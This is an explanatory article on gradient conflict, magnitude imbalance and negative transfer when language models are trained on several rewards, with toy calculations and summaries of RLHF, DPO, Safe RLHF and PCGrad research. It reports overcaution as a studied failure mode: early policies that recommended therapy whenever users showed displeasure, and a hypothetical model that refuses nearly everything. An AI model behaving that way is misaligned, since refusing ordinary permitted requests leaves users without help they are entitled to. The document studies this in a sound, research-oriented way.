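# Gradient conflict and negative transfer when language models are trained on several rewards

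## Training one language model on several objectives

Training a large language model adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that its behaviour depends on. Developers usually want one model to be helpful, safe and capable, and training for each of these objectives changes the weights in a different way. Gradient conflict occurs when a change that serves one objective works against another. Negative transfer occurs when a model trained on several objectives ends up worse at one of them than a model trained on that one alone.

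Suppose a user asks for the electrical details of a circuit that sets off a firework composition from a distance. A display technician or someone building a bomb could need the answer. Training for helpfulness favours a full reply, while training for safety favours withholding the details. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave such a request to o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It answered in full, then refused a blunter request for the same information.

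If a user wants a summary of a news article, an accurate summary is the better response by the standard of either helpfulness or harmlessness. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found both compatible and conflicting objectives when training models to predict which of two responses people prefer. Adding judgements about summaries to the training data did not reduce their large models' performance on helpfulness or harmlessness. But a model trained only on helpfulness judgements did much worse than chance at predicting harmlessness judgements, and vice versa.

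### Loss, gradient and training step

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on an objective. The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight in the model, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases.

Take a toy model with two weights, and let loss 1 stand for helpfulness and loss 2 for safety. Say the gradient of loss 1 is $g_1 = (4, 0)$. Raising the first weight by 0.01 then raises the helpfulness loss by about 0.04, and small changes to the second weight make no difference. A training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

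$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, d$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $d$ is the chosen direction, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small positive number that scales the step. With $d = g_1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the first weight falls by 0.04 and the helpfulness loss falls by about 0.16. In general, a step changes loss $i$ by about $-\eta\, (g_i \cdot d)$, where the inner product $g_i \cdot d$ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Objective $i$ therefore improves, to first order, when $g_i \cdot d$ is positive. This approximation can fail if the step is too large, because the gradient describes the loss only close to the current weights.

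Fine-tuning, the further training of a model that already writes fluent text, does not have to update every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains pairs of small matrices whose products are added to them. For example, a 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA can add to it the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, and train only the 65,536 entries of those two matrices. Each objective's gradient then covers only those entries, so comparing two objectives' gradients involves far fewer numbers.

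### From preferences to a policy

No formula measures helpfulness, so developers estimate it from comparisons between responses. Labellers see a prompt with two responses and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, on these pairs until the preferred responses tend to score higher. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer one response to the other. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if they differ by 2, the higher-scoring response is preferred with a probability of about 88%.

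In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses and a reward model scores them. Each training step makes responses that scored better than expected more probable and the others less probable. The difference between a response's score and the expected score is called the advantage. Most set-ups also penalise the policy for moving far from a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data.

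Taking several training steps on one batch of responses saves work, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that it often damages the policy. To reduce this risk, PPO (proximal policy optimization) tracks the ratio of the new to the old probability of what the policy wrote, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. PPO estimates the expected reward with a second network, the value model.

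For language models the value model is typically about as large as the policy, which is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization) to do without it. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

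where std is the standard deviation. The division has a side effect, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out: prompts on which the responses barely differ in correctness get extra weight.

DPO (direct preference optimization) drops the separate reward model as well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a policy can train on the preference pairs directly, with the loss

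$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model is $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid, $\beta$ sets how close the policy stays to the reference, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the data. A gradient step on this loss raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, most strongly for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order.

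### Adding the objectives together

All of this assumes a single reward or a single set of preferences. With several, the usual course is a weighted sum, also called scalarization. In reinforcement learning the developer adds the rewards, $r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$, and proceeds as before. With DPO there is one loss per objective, each with its own preference pairs, and the developer adds the losses. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, write out what happens to the gradients in that case. The slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes, so

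$$\nabla (w_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + w_2 \mathcal{L}_2) = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2$$

If the toy model has a safety gradient $g_2 = (-1, 1)$ and both weights in the sum are 1, the combined direction is $d = (3, 1)$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the helpfulness loss falls by about 0.12, since $g_1 \cdot d = 12$, and the safety loss rises by about 0.02, since $g_2 \cdot d = -2$. The total loss, which is all this procedure minimises, falls by about 0.10.

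*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) calls the weighted sum a standard approach for GRPO with several rewards, and large models do use versions of it. The reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) was first trained on two equally weighted rewards, one for correct answers and one for correct format. Its developers later added a reward for keeping to one language, even though this slightly reduced performance. Losing ability by training for desired behaviour is known as an alignment tax. Helpfulness and safety had separate reward models, and each general prompt belonged to one of the two datasets and received only that dataset's score. No single response therefore had to satisfy both reward models, although every prompt updated the same weights.

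GRPO normalises rewards after adding them, which can hide how many objectives a response satisfied. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other earns one reward or both, so satisfying two objectives brings no stronger push than satisfying one. They also found that when one objective is much easier than the rest, the policy often concentrates on it almost regardless of the weights, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ are a loose guide to what a model will end up prioritising.

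### A limit in place of a fixed weight

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead has the developer set a limit on harm and adjusts the weight automatically. Labellers ranked each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, the fuller answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings, together with labels marking each response safe or unsafe, train a cost model that tends to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. The policy then maximises average reward while keeping average cost within a threshold.

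To solve this, Dai and colleagues minimise $-J_R + \lambda J_C$, where $J_R$ is the average reward and $J_C$ is the average cost relative to a limit. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \geq 0$ grows while the cost exceeds the limit and shrinks when the cost is below it. Each step still uses a weighted sum of two gradients, but the weight on safety changes with how safe the model currently is.

Safe RLHF compared its method with seven fixed weights on the harmfulness penalty, from 0.01 to 100, starting from Alpaca-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and using GPT-4 as the judge. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided these extremes but still did worse than Safe RLHF. No weights between 2 and 5 were tested, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap. After three rounds of the full procedure,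 the share of responses that people flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. Each round also added new labels, and from the second round new adversarial prompts, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the constraint alone.

Dai and colleagues first required every response to be safe, but reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so they relaxed the requirement to a limit on the average across responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and uses a framework that does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the base model's weights frozen and applies the trade-off between reward and cost as the model generates text, so the two objectives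 do not compete over those weights.

### Pareto optimality and two bad compromises

Judging any of these methods requires a way to compare models on two scores at once. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other available model dominates it. Here are four imaginary models, scored out of 100:

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Pareto optimal? |
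|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | Yes |
| B | 75 | 80 | Yes |
| C | 60 | 60 | No, B is better on both |
| D | 10 | 99 | Yes |

Model D refuses nearly everything, but it is still Pareto optimal because no other model in the table is as safe. So a model can be Pareto optimal without being good. Model C is mediocre on both scores, and it is not Pareto optimal because Model B scores higher on both.

If a weighted sum gives helpfulness a weight of 1 and safety a weight of $w$, model A has the highest total when $w$ is below about 0.38, B when $w$ is between that and about 3.4, and D when $w$ is higher. D can therefore be the best model under the developer's chosen weights. No positive weights give C a higher total than B, so if training on a weighted sum of these scores ends at C when B is attainable, the optimisation has not maximised that sum.

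Training on a single objective easily produces something like D. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Mistral-7B, another open model of about seven billion weights, on one objective at a time. Before this training, the model scored 2.33 on helpfulness and 1.78 on harmlessness, as measured by their scoring models. Safety training alone lowered its helpfulness score to −7.21 and raised its harmlessness score to 13.05, with 99.48% of its responses harmless. Helpfulness training alone raised its helpfulness score to 9.52 and lowered its harmlessness score to −11.77, with 38.88% of its responses harmless.

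Li and colleagues' results also contain a C. Safe RLHF scored 5.02 on helpfulness and 1.83 on harmlessness, and every other method they trained on both objectives beat it on both. This contrasts with the success that Dai and colleagues report. Li and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own, and researchers often tune other people's methods less than their own, so the result is weak evidence against Safe RLHF itself. It is better evidence that the same starting model, trained for the same two goals, can end up at a dominated point or well clear of it depending on the training procedure.

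### Whether the objectives force the compromise

A model must choose between the objectives when it answers the firework request, because no response can both supply the firing details and withhold them. But it can refuse that request and still answer others.

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The team attributed this to too much optimisation for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. Much of the problem came from the data. A flat refusal is probably enough to score very well on a harmful prompt, and it is easy to learn. Labellers had also picked the *more* harmful of each pair of responses, so the data contained little about what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

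Yuan and colleagues changed the reward to the product of a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, each between 0 and 1. Under an equally weighted sum, a useless refusal ($h = 0$, $s = 1$) and a fully helpful but dangerous answer ($h = 1$, $s = 0$) would each earn 1. Under the product each earns 0, while a safe reply with an $h$ of 0.6 earns 0.6. The helpfulness score also gives credit to refusals that give a reason and offer alternatives. A controlled comparison on about 9,000 safety-related prompts used two models that differed only in their safety training. The model with the new training was safer on ambiguous requests like the firework one, about as safe on the others, and more helpful when its responses were safe, so the older refusal training had left room to improve both safety and helpfulness.

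Neither experiment measured gradients. Better data or a better reward can improve a model on both objectives whether or not the gradients had been in conflict. To attribute a result like model C to gradient conflict, an experiment would also have to hold the data and rewards fixed and show that opposing gradients on the shared weights kept the model from reaching B.

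## When gradients oppose each other and when that does harm

Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative. The toy model's helpfulness gradient $g_1 = (4, 0)$ and safety gradient $g_2 = (-1, 1)$ conflict because their inner product is −4. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step with $d = g_1$ raises the safety loss by about 0.04, and a step with $d = g_2$ raises the helpfulness loss by the same amount.

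Longer gradients have larger inner products, so researchers usually report the cosine similarity, which divides out the lengths:

$$\cos\phi = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{|g_1|\,|g_2|} = \frac{-4}{4\sqrt{2}} \approx -0.71$$

Here $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients, 135° for this pair. Conflict begins at 90°, where the cosine is zero.

The cosine compares whole gradients, so it can be positive even when the gradients have opposite signs for some weights. For example, the gradients $(4, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have an inner product of 3 but opposite signs for the second weight. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that in training on several wordings of the same task, the cosines were consistently positive and fairly high, but many entries still had opposite signs.

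### When a joint step makes an objective worse

The toy model's joint step, along $g_1 + g_2 = (3, 1)$, made it less safe. To see when this happens in general, expand the inner product of $g_2$ with the sum:

$$g_2 \cdot (g_1 + g_2) = |g_1|\,|g_2|\cos\phi + |g_2|^2$$

This is negative exactly when

$$\cos\phi < -\frac{|g_2|}{|g_1|}$$

For the toy model the threshold is −1.41/4, or about −0.35, and the cosine of −0.71 is well below it. Shortening the helpfulness gradient to $(1.5, 0)$ leaves the cosine at −0.71 but moves the threshold to −0.94. The sum of the two gradients is then $(0.5, 1)$, which has positive inner products with both (0.75 with helpfulness and 0.5 with safety), so both objectives improve. The boundary between harming and improving safety is at $(2, 0)$, where the joint step leaves safety unchanged.

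A cosine cannot be lower than −1, so the joint step $g_1 + g_2$ can harm objective 2 only if $g_2$ is shorter than $g_1$. The same holds with the objectives swapped, so if the gradients have equal length, the step harms neither objective to first order, however strongly they conflict. The step also cannot harm both objectives at once, because $g_1 \cdot (g_1 + g_2)$ and $g_2 \cdot (g_1 + g_2)$ add up to $|g_1 + g_2|^2$, which is never negative.

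Changing the weights in the sum changes the gradients' effective lengths. If safety gets a weight of 3, the combined direction is $(1, 3)$, and its inner products with the two gradients are 4 and 2. Any safety weight between 2 and 4 makes this step improve both objectives.

The literature also uses "conflict" in a second sense. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies it to an average gradient that opposes at least one objective's gradient, which is the harm condition above. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) calls gradients "strong non-conflicting" if no pair has a negative inner product, and "weak non-conflicting" if the combined update opposes none of them. The pair $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1, 1)$ is weak non-conflicting even though its inner product is negative. Counting pairs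 with negative inner products will therefore overstate how often joint steps do harm.

### The tragic triad

The harm condition holds for very small steps. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider larger steps. They agree that conflict alone is not harmful, and propose that it becomes harmful when combined with a large difference in gradient length and high positive curvature. They call these three conditions the tragic triad.

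Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes along the step. If it is high and positive, a loss falls by less, or rises by more, than the gradient predicts. In the toy model, the first-order estimate for a step along $(3, 1)$ was a fall of 0.12 in the helpfulness loss and a rise of 0.02 in the safety loss. If each loss also has a curvature of 200 in that direction, this adds about 0.10 to each. The helpfulness loss now falls by only 0.02, the safety loss rises by 0.12, and the total loss rises by 0.10 instead of falling by 0.10.

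Yu and colleagues measure how alike two gradients are in length with

$$\Phi(g_1, g_2) = \frac{2\,|g_1|\,|g_2|}{|g_1|^2 + |g_2|^2}$$

which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge. The toy pair has $\Phi = 11.3/18 \approx 0.63$.

Their remedy, PCGrad, is a projection that removes from each gradient the part opposing the other. They prove a theorem about when one projected step leaves the total loss no higher than one plain step along $g_1 + g_2$. Let $L$ be an upper bound on how fast the gradient of the total loss can change, and $\ell$ a lower bound on the average curvature along the plain step, so that $\ell \leq L$. Projection does at least as well if all of these hold:

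1. $\cos\phi \leq -\Phi$. The gradients must conflict enough, given how unequal they are. The toy pair passes, since −0.71 is below −0.63.
2. $\ell \geq \xi L$, where $\xi = (1 - \cos^2\phi)\,|g_1 - g_2|^2 / |g_1 + g_2|^2$. The curvature along the step must be a large enough fraction of the maximum. For the toy pair $\xi = 0.5 \times 26/10 = 1.3$, which would require more curvature than the maximum, so this condition fails. It could hold if the helpfulness gradient were $(10, 0)$, for which $\xi$ is about 0.74.
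3. $\eta \geq 2/(\ell - \xi L)$. The learning rate must be large enough for the curvature to matter.

The third condition holds only at high learning rates. It implies $\eta \geq 2/\ell$, and an inequality in the proof shows that the plain step then cannot lower the total loss. With the $(10, 0)$ gradient and the greatest possible curvature, the learning rate would have to be at least $7.8/L$, whereas Yu and colleagues' convergence theorem for PCGrad assumes a rate of at most $1/L$. So their comparison theorem covers only plain steps that overshoot, and it does not guarantee that the projected step lowers the loss either. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so projection may also give a lower loss than the plain step where they fail, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this at ordinary learning rates.

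The experimental support is more direct. Yu and colleagues built a problem with two weights in which each loss forms a deep, curved valley, then ran Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, for 500,000 updates. Adam stalled short of the optimum at a point where all three parts of the triad were present. This shows that the triad can stop training, at least in a problem designed to have it.

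Yu and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm on two tasks, reaching and pressing a button, and examined the first 100 iterations. Curvature was positive and increasing. Among the steps with conflict, the theorem's first condition and the requirement that $\xi$ be at most 1 held most of the time until the model trained with projection began to solve the second task, and less often after that. This fits the idea that the triad had been blocking progress, though the gradients might also have changed because the model had started to learn. They did not check the learning-rate condition.

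### Conflict at the end of training

A point is Pareto stationary if no small step improves every objective to first order. For two objectives, *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) writes the condition as

$$\alpha g_1 + (1 - \alpha) g_2 = 0 \quad \text{for some } \alpha \in [0, 1]$$

At a Pareto stationary point where neither gradient is zero, $g_1$ must be a negative multiple of $g_2$, so their cosine is exactly −1. At any smaller angle a common descent direction exists, such as $(1, 3)$ for the toy pair. Désidéri (2012), in *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization*, showed how to construct such a direction and proved that following it leads to a Pareto stationary point. With three or more objectives, a convex combination of the gradients can be zero without any two being exactly opposed, but at least one pair must conflict unless every gradient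 with a positive coefficient is zero.

A toy model has a single weight $x$, a helpfulness loss of $(x - 1)^2$ and a safety loss of $x^2$. Training on their sum starts at $x = 3$, where the gradients are 4 and 6. Because the gradients have the same sign, both losses fall until $x$ reaches 1. Between 0 and 1 the gradients have opposite signs, and training settles at $x = 0.5$, where they are −1 and 1. The cosine between them has gone from 1 to −1, but the conflict does no harm because it appeared only when $x$ entered the range from 0 to 1, where every value is Pareto optimal.

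When training on a weighted sum converges to a minimum, $w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 = 0$, so the full gradients are either both zero or exactly opposed. Strong conflict late in a run may therefore mean that the model has already reached a trade-off between the rewards.

The model may also be stuck at a point that is not Pareto optimal. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, point out that every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary but the reverse may not be true. Small steps cannot reveal a better model on the far side of a ridge in the loss. According to *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022), the two conditions coincide when all the losses are strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with curvature that stays above some positive minimum, but the losses of neural networks generally are not. The cosine therefore cannot distinguish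 an unavoidable trade-off from a failure of optimisation, whereas finding a model that is better on both objectives would show that optimisation had failed.

### Disagreement, conflict, negative transfer and trade-offs

None of the following claims implies the next, although they are easy to conflate: the labels disagree, the gradients conflict, joint training made the model worse, and the objectives trade off.

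Labels disagree when people prefer one response, $y_a$, for helpfulness and the other, $y_b$, for harmlessness, as with Dai and colleagues' serial-killer prompt. Training with DPO on those two labels gives exactly opposed gradients, because both are multiples of the gradient of $\log \rho(y_a) - \log \rho(y_b)$, with opposite signs. But a training step averages over many prompts, so the averaged gradients can still align if the labels agree on most of them. Gradients can also conflict when no labels disagree, because two datasets with no prompts in common still update the same weights.

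Negative transfer is identified by comparing the performance of finished models. *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* (2026) tested for it on three language-understanding tasks: inference, paraphrase detection and sentiment. Separate LoRA training for each task gave an average score of 89.9. Joint training gave 88.4, and every task lost about 1.5 points. Some of that loss may come from limited capacity, since the tasks shared one set of added matrices in joint training.

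Clear negative transfer can occur even when the optimisation succeeds. In the one-weight example, training on either objective alone brings its loss to 0, while joint training leaves both losses at 0.25. No other value of $x$ would lower both. If the objectives really do trade off, a balanced model will always do worse than a specialised one on at least one of them.

*ForkMerge* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls negative transfer weak if it occurs at a particular weighting of the objectives, and strong if it occurs at every positive weight on the second objective. Retuning the weights can fix only the weak kind. The one-weight example shows strong negative transfer, since any positive weight on safety moves $x$ away from the best value for helpfulness.

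To show that a loss of performance was avoidable, researchers need to find a model that does better on every objective. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) reports one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and code, using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Training on one subject after another lowered accuracy on all four, with logic falling from 31% to 9%. Training on all four mixed together raised accuracy on logic to 34% and beat the sequential model on every subject. The sequential model was therefore in the position of model C, and the subjects themselves had not forced the loss. The loss came from the training schedule. Because sequential training never adds the subjects' gradients together, this result is little evidence about conflict within a joint step.

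### How well conflict predicts negative transfer

Weight decay is a familiar case of conflict without negative transfer. It penalizes large weights, and the gradient of that penalty can oppose the task's gradient. This slows the fall in training loss, but the model may do better on new data because it fits the training examples less closely. Jiang and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a partly trained image classifier. They applied one joint step at a time and compared the cosine between the gradients with the resulting change in validation performance. The two were not strongly correlated, either for weight decay or for real second tasks, and negative transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely. Negative transfer was more likely when the added task made the training data less like the target task's test data.

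Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) followed whole training runs rather than single steps in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* They trained target tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, with different groups of companion tasks. Poor alignment between the target gradient and the joint gradient was associated with worse optimisation, including sharper minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot. But it had almost no correlation with accuracy on test images. The fish classification task did best with the companions whose joint gradient was least aligned with its own.

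Mueller and colleagues also compared joint and single-task models at equal training loss. Differences in test performance appeared within a few epochs (passes through the training data), long before either run converged. This timing is hard to explain if conflict causes negative transfer mainly by stopping training early. However, low alignment in their experiment does not necessarily mean a negative cosine, and they varied the amount of conflict only on image tasks.

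In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, Kang (2025) found the opposite case, negative transfer without measured conflict, in a small network that predicts the properties of metal alloys. Training jointly with electrical resistivity and a third property lowered the $R^2$ for hardness, roughly the share of variation that the predictions explain, from 0.832 to 0.724, or to 0.694 with a more elaborate network. Kang reports angles of 66° to 75° between gradients, below the 90° at which conflict begins. The training set had about 65 times as many resistivity samples as hardness samples, which is another possible cause of the lower score.

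The alloy result is less clear than it looks, because PCGrad raised the hardness score to 0.855. PCGrad changes gradients only when they conflict, so if it caused the improvement, gradients must have conflicted at some steps in ways the reported angles do not show. The hardness test set also had only 120 samples.

The cosine between $g_1$ and $g_2$ also cannot predict transfer on its own because it is the same in either order, while transfer often depends on the direction. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A helps B while B hurts A*, fine-tuned language models on mixtures of 6,000 examples, with task types generated from one set of neuroscience papers. On a 32-billion-parameter model, using definitions in place of an average task type raised accuracy on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, by 5.3 percentage points. Adding multi-hop questions to a mixture lowered accuracy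 on definitions by 1.9 points. They found effects with clearly opposite signs in 3 of 28 pairs of task types on that model and 4 of 28 on another. They left the target task out of training each time, so they measured how one task's data affects another task, which is close to joint training but not identical. The harm condition allows for some asymmetry, but only because it uses the gradients' lengths as well as the cosine.

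### Cancellation and starvation

Conflicting gradients can lead to a bad compromise by largely cancelling each other. Suppose the gradient is $(4, 0)$ for the helpfulness loss and $(-4, 1)$ for the safety loss, so their sum is $(0, 1)$. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on either objective alone would lower its loss by at least 0.16. The joint step lowers the safety loss by only 0.01 and leaves the helpfulness loss unchanged. This does no harm if the model is already at a good trade-off, but if better models lie further along that shallow direction, training may take very long to reach them or stop before it does.

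Successive steps can also cancel each other. In *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent*, Liu and colleagues ran Adam from five starting points on a modified version of the two-valley problem. In two of the runs, one objective's gradient dominated the other's, and the weights jumped back and forth between the walls of a steep valley without moving along its floor. PCGrad and two other methods that alter the gradients reached the set of Pareto optimal points from all five starting points.

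The other route is starvation, where the larger gradient takes up nearly all of the update, and it can happen without conflict. With gradients of $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$, the inner product is zero, and a joint step lowers the helpfulness loss by 0.16 and the safety loss by 0.0001. Both objectives improve at every step, but after a run of ordinary length the model has hardly been trained for safety. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (Wu, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) reports imbalances of this kind in language models trained with reinforcement learning. Some tasks produced much larger gradients than others and so dominated the updates, even though the model sometimes improved much less on them.

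## When one gradient is much larger than another

Magnitude imbalance is a large difference in length between the gradients of two objectives. It gives the objective with the shorter gradient little influence on the joint step, and it makes even weak conflict harmful to that objective. If $g_1$ is 100 times longer than $g_2$, the harm condition implies that a joint step makes objective 2 worse whenever the cosine between the gradients is below −0.01.

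### Where the differences come from

The simplest cause is the scale of the loss. Multiplying a loss by 100 makes its gradient 100 times larger but doesn't move its minimum. In *GradNorm*, Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on two regression tasks that had the same form, except that one had outputs 100 times larger. When the two losses were weighted equally, the task with the larger outputs kept the network from learning the other.

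Response length also affects gradient size. Fine-tuning losses often average over tokens (words and word fragments). *LESS* (2024) found that the resulting gradients are much smaller for long responses, and *In Good GRACEs* (2025) reports that their size falls roughly as $1/\log T$ for a response of $T$ tokens. By that rule, a 1,000-token answer has a gradient about two-thirds as large as that of a 100-token answer. This is probably because a larger share of the tokens in long responses contribute little to the gradient.

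A gradient also shrinks toward zero as its loss approaches a minimum. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares two gradients in language models trained as agents, one for predicting the model's own actions and one for predicting what the environment returns. The environment gradient ended up about 41 times as long as the action gradient when training covered only the actions, but the ratio stayed near 0.5 when training covered both.

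In reinforcement learning, rewards that vary more between responses to the same prompt tend to give larger gradients, according to an analysis in *GoLongRL* (2026). GRPO gets no gradient from a prompt on which every response earns the same reward. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues found in *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) that such prompts were much more common in ARC, a set of puzzles about inferring a rule from examples, than in a set of logic puzzles. Two tasks with equal weights can therefore contribute very different amounts to the total gradient.

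A sparse signal can also have the longer gradient. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combined GRPO, using one right-or-wrong reward per response, with distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher's probabilities at every token. Across 12 pairings of model and dataset, the reward gradient averaged 1,423 to 12,705 times as long as the distillation gradient. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model with the correct answer in its prompt, so teacher and student probably agreed on most tokens from the start.

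At a ratio of 3,400 and equal weights, the distillation loss rises whenever the cosine is below about −0.0003. The average cosine in Jiang and colleagues' Qwen models was −0.009, which is well below this threshold even though the gradients are almost perpendicular. In the run they plot, the distillation loss did rise, even though it was part of the training objective.

### Rescaling both gradients to length 1

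Dividing each toy gradient by its length gives $u_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_2 \approx (-0.71, 0.71)$, which add up to $d \approx (0.29, 0.71)$. The inner products of $d$ with the original gradients are about 1.17 and 0.41, so both objectives improve. With a learning rate of 0.01, the helpfulness loss falls by about 0.012 and the safety loss by about 0.004. The gains are small partly because this step is only a quarter as long as the step along $(3, 1)$, and a higher learning rate could make up for that.

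With two objectives this works for almost any pair of gradients. Since $u_1$ has length 1,

$$u_1 \cdot (u_1 + u_2) = |u_1|^2 + u_1 \cdot u_2 = 1 + \cos\phi$$

and the same holds for $u_2$. Multiplying by the original lengths gives $g_i \cdot d = |g_i|(1 + \cos\phi)$, which is positive unless the cosine is exactly −1. In that case $u_1$ and $u_2$ cancel and the model does not move. But the point is then Pareto stationary, so no other small step would have improved both objectives to first order either.

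For the toy pair, rescaling is equivalent to a weighted sum that gives safety 2.83 times the weight of helpfulness, which is within the range of 2 to 4 that improves both. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) proves that when two gradients have equal length, several methods designed to handle conflict, including CAGrad from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent*, also weight them equally. *Injecting Imbalance Sensitivity for Multi-Task Learning* (2025) points out that when the lengths differ greatly, CAGrad's direction can lean towards the dominant gradient and fail to improve some objectives.

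The argument fails with three objectives. Suppose a third objective has the same gradient as safety, $(-1, 1)$. The three unit vectors sum to about $(-0.41, 1.41)$, and a step in that direction makes the model less helpful, even though a direction such as $(1, 3)$ would improve all three objectives. In general, objective 1 improves only if $1 + \cos\phi_{12} + \cos\phi_{13}$ is positive, and two cosines can add up to less than −1. The result therefore depends on how the developer divides up the objectives, since splitting safety into two similar losses doubles its weight. *Discovery of Visual Semantics by Unsupervised and Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2017) describes another failure, in which two of the three gradients cancel and the update follows only the third.

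Unit-length gradients also do not get shorter as training nears a minimum, so only the learning-rate schedule can shrink the steps. One fix, used in *Dual-Balancing for Multi-Task Learning* (2023), is to multiply the sum by a factor that is small only when all the gradients are short. Another is to scale the sum so that the weights on the original gradients add up to 1. In *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*, Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) prove that training approaches Pareto stationarity if every update is a weighted average of the gradients and opposes none of them, the losses are smooth, and the step size is suitable. Their theorem covers this second fix when there are two objectives.

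### GradNorm

Chen and colleagues' method, GradNorm, adjusts the loss weights during training. It aims to make the objectives learn at similar rates, which may require gradients of different lengths. Take the toy pair with both loss weights at 1, and suppose that the helpfulness loss has fallen to 40% of its starting value and the safety loss to 80%. One iteration then goes as follows:

1. Measure the length of each weighted gradient, $G_i = |w_i g_i|$, and take the average $\bar{G}$. The lengths are 4 and 1.41, so $\bar{G} = 2.71$. To save computation, GradNorm usually measures them only on the last layer that the objectives share.
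2. Divide each loss by its starting value, then divide the results by their average to get $r_i$. The average of 0.4 and 0.8 is 0.6, so $r_1 = 0.67$ and $r_2 = 1.33$. A higher value means slower learning.
3. Set a target length of $\bar{G}\, r_i^{\alpha}$ for each objective. The exponent $\alpha$ controls the strength of the balancing. With $\alpha = 1$ the targets are 1.80 for helpfulness and 3.61 for safety. With $\alpha = 0$ both would be 2.71.
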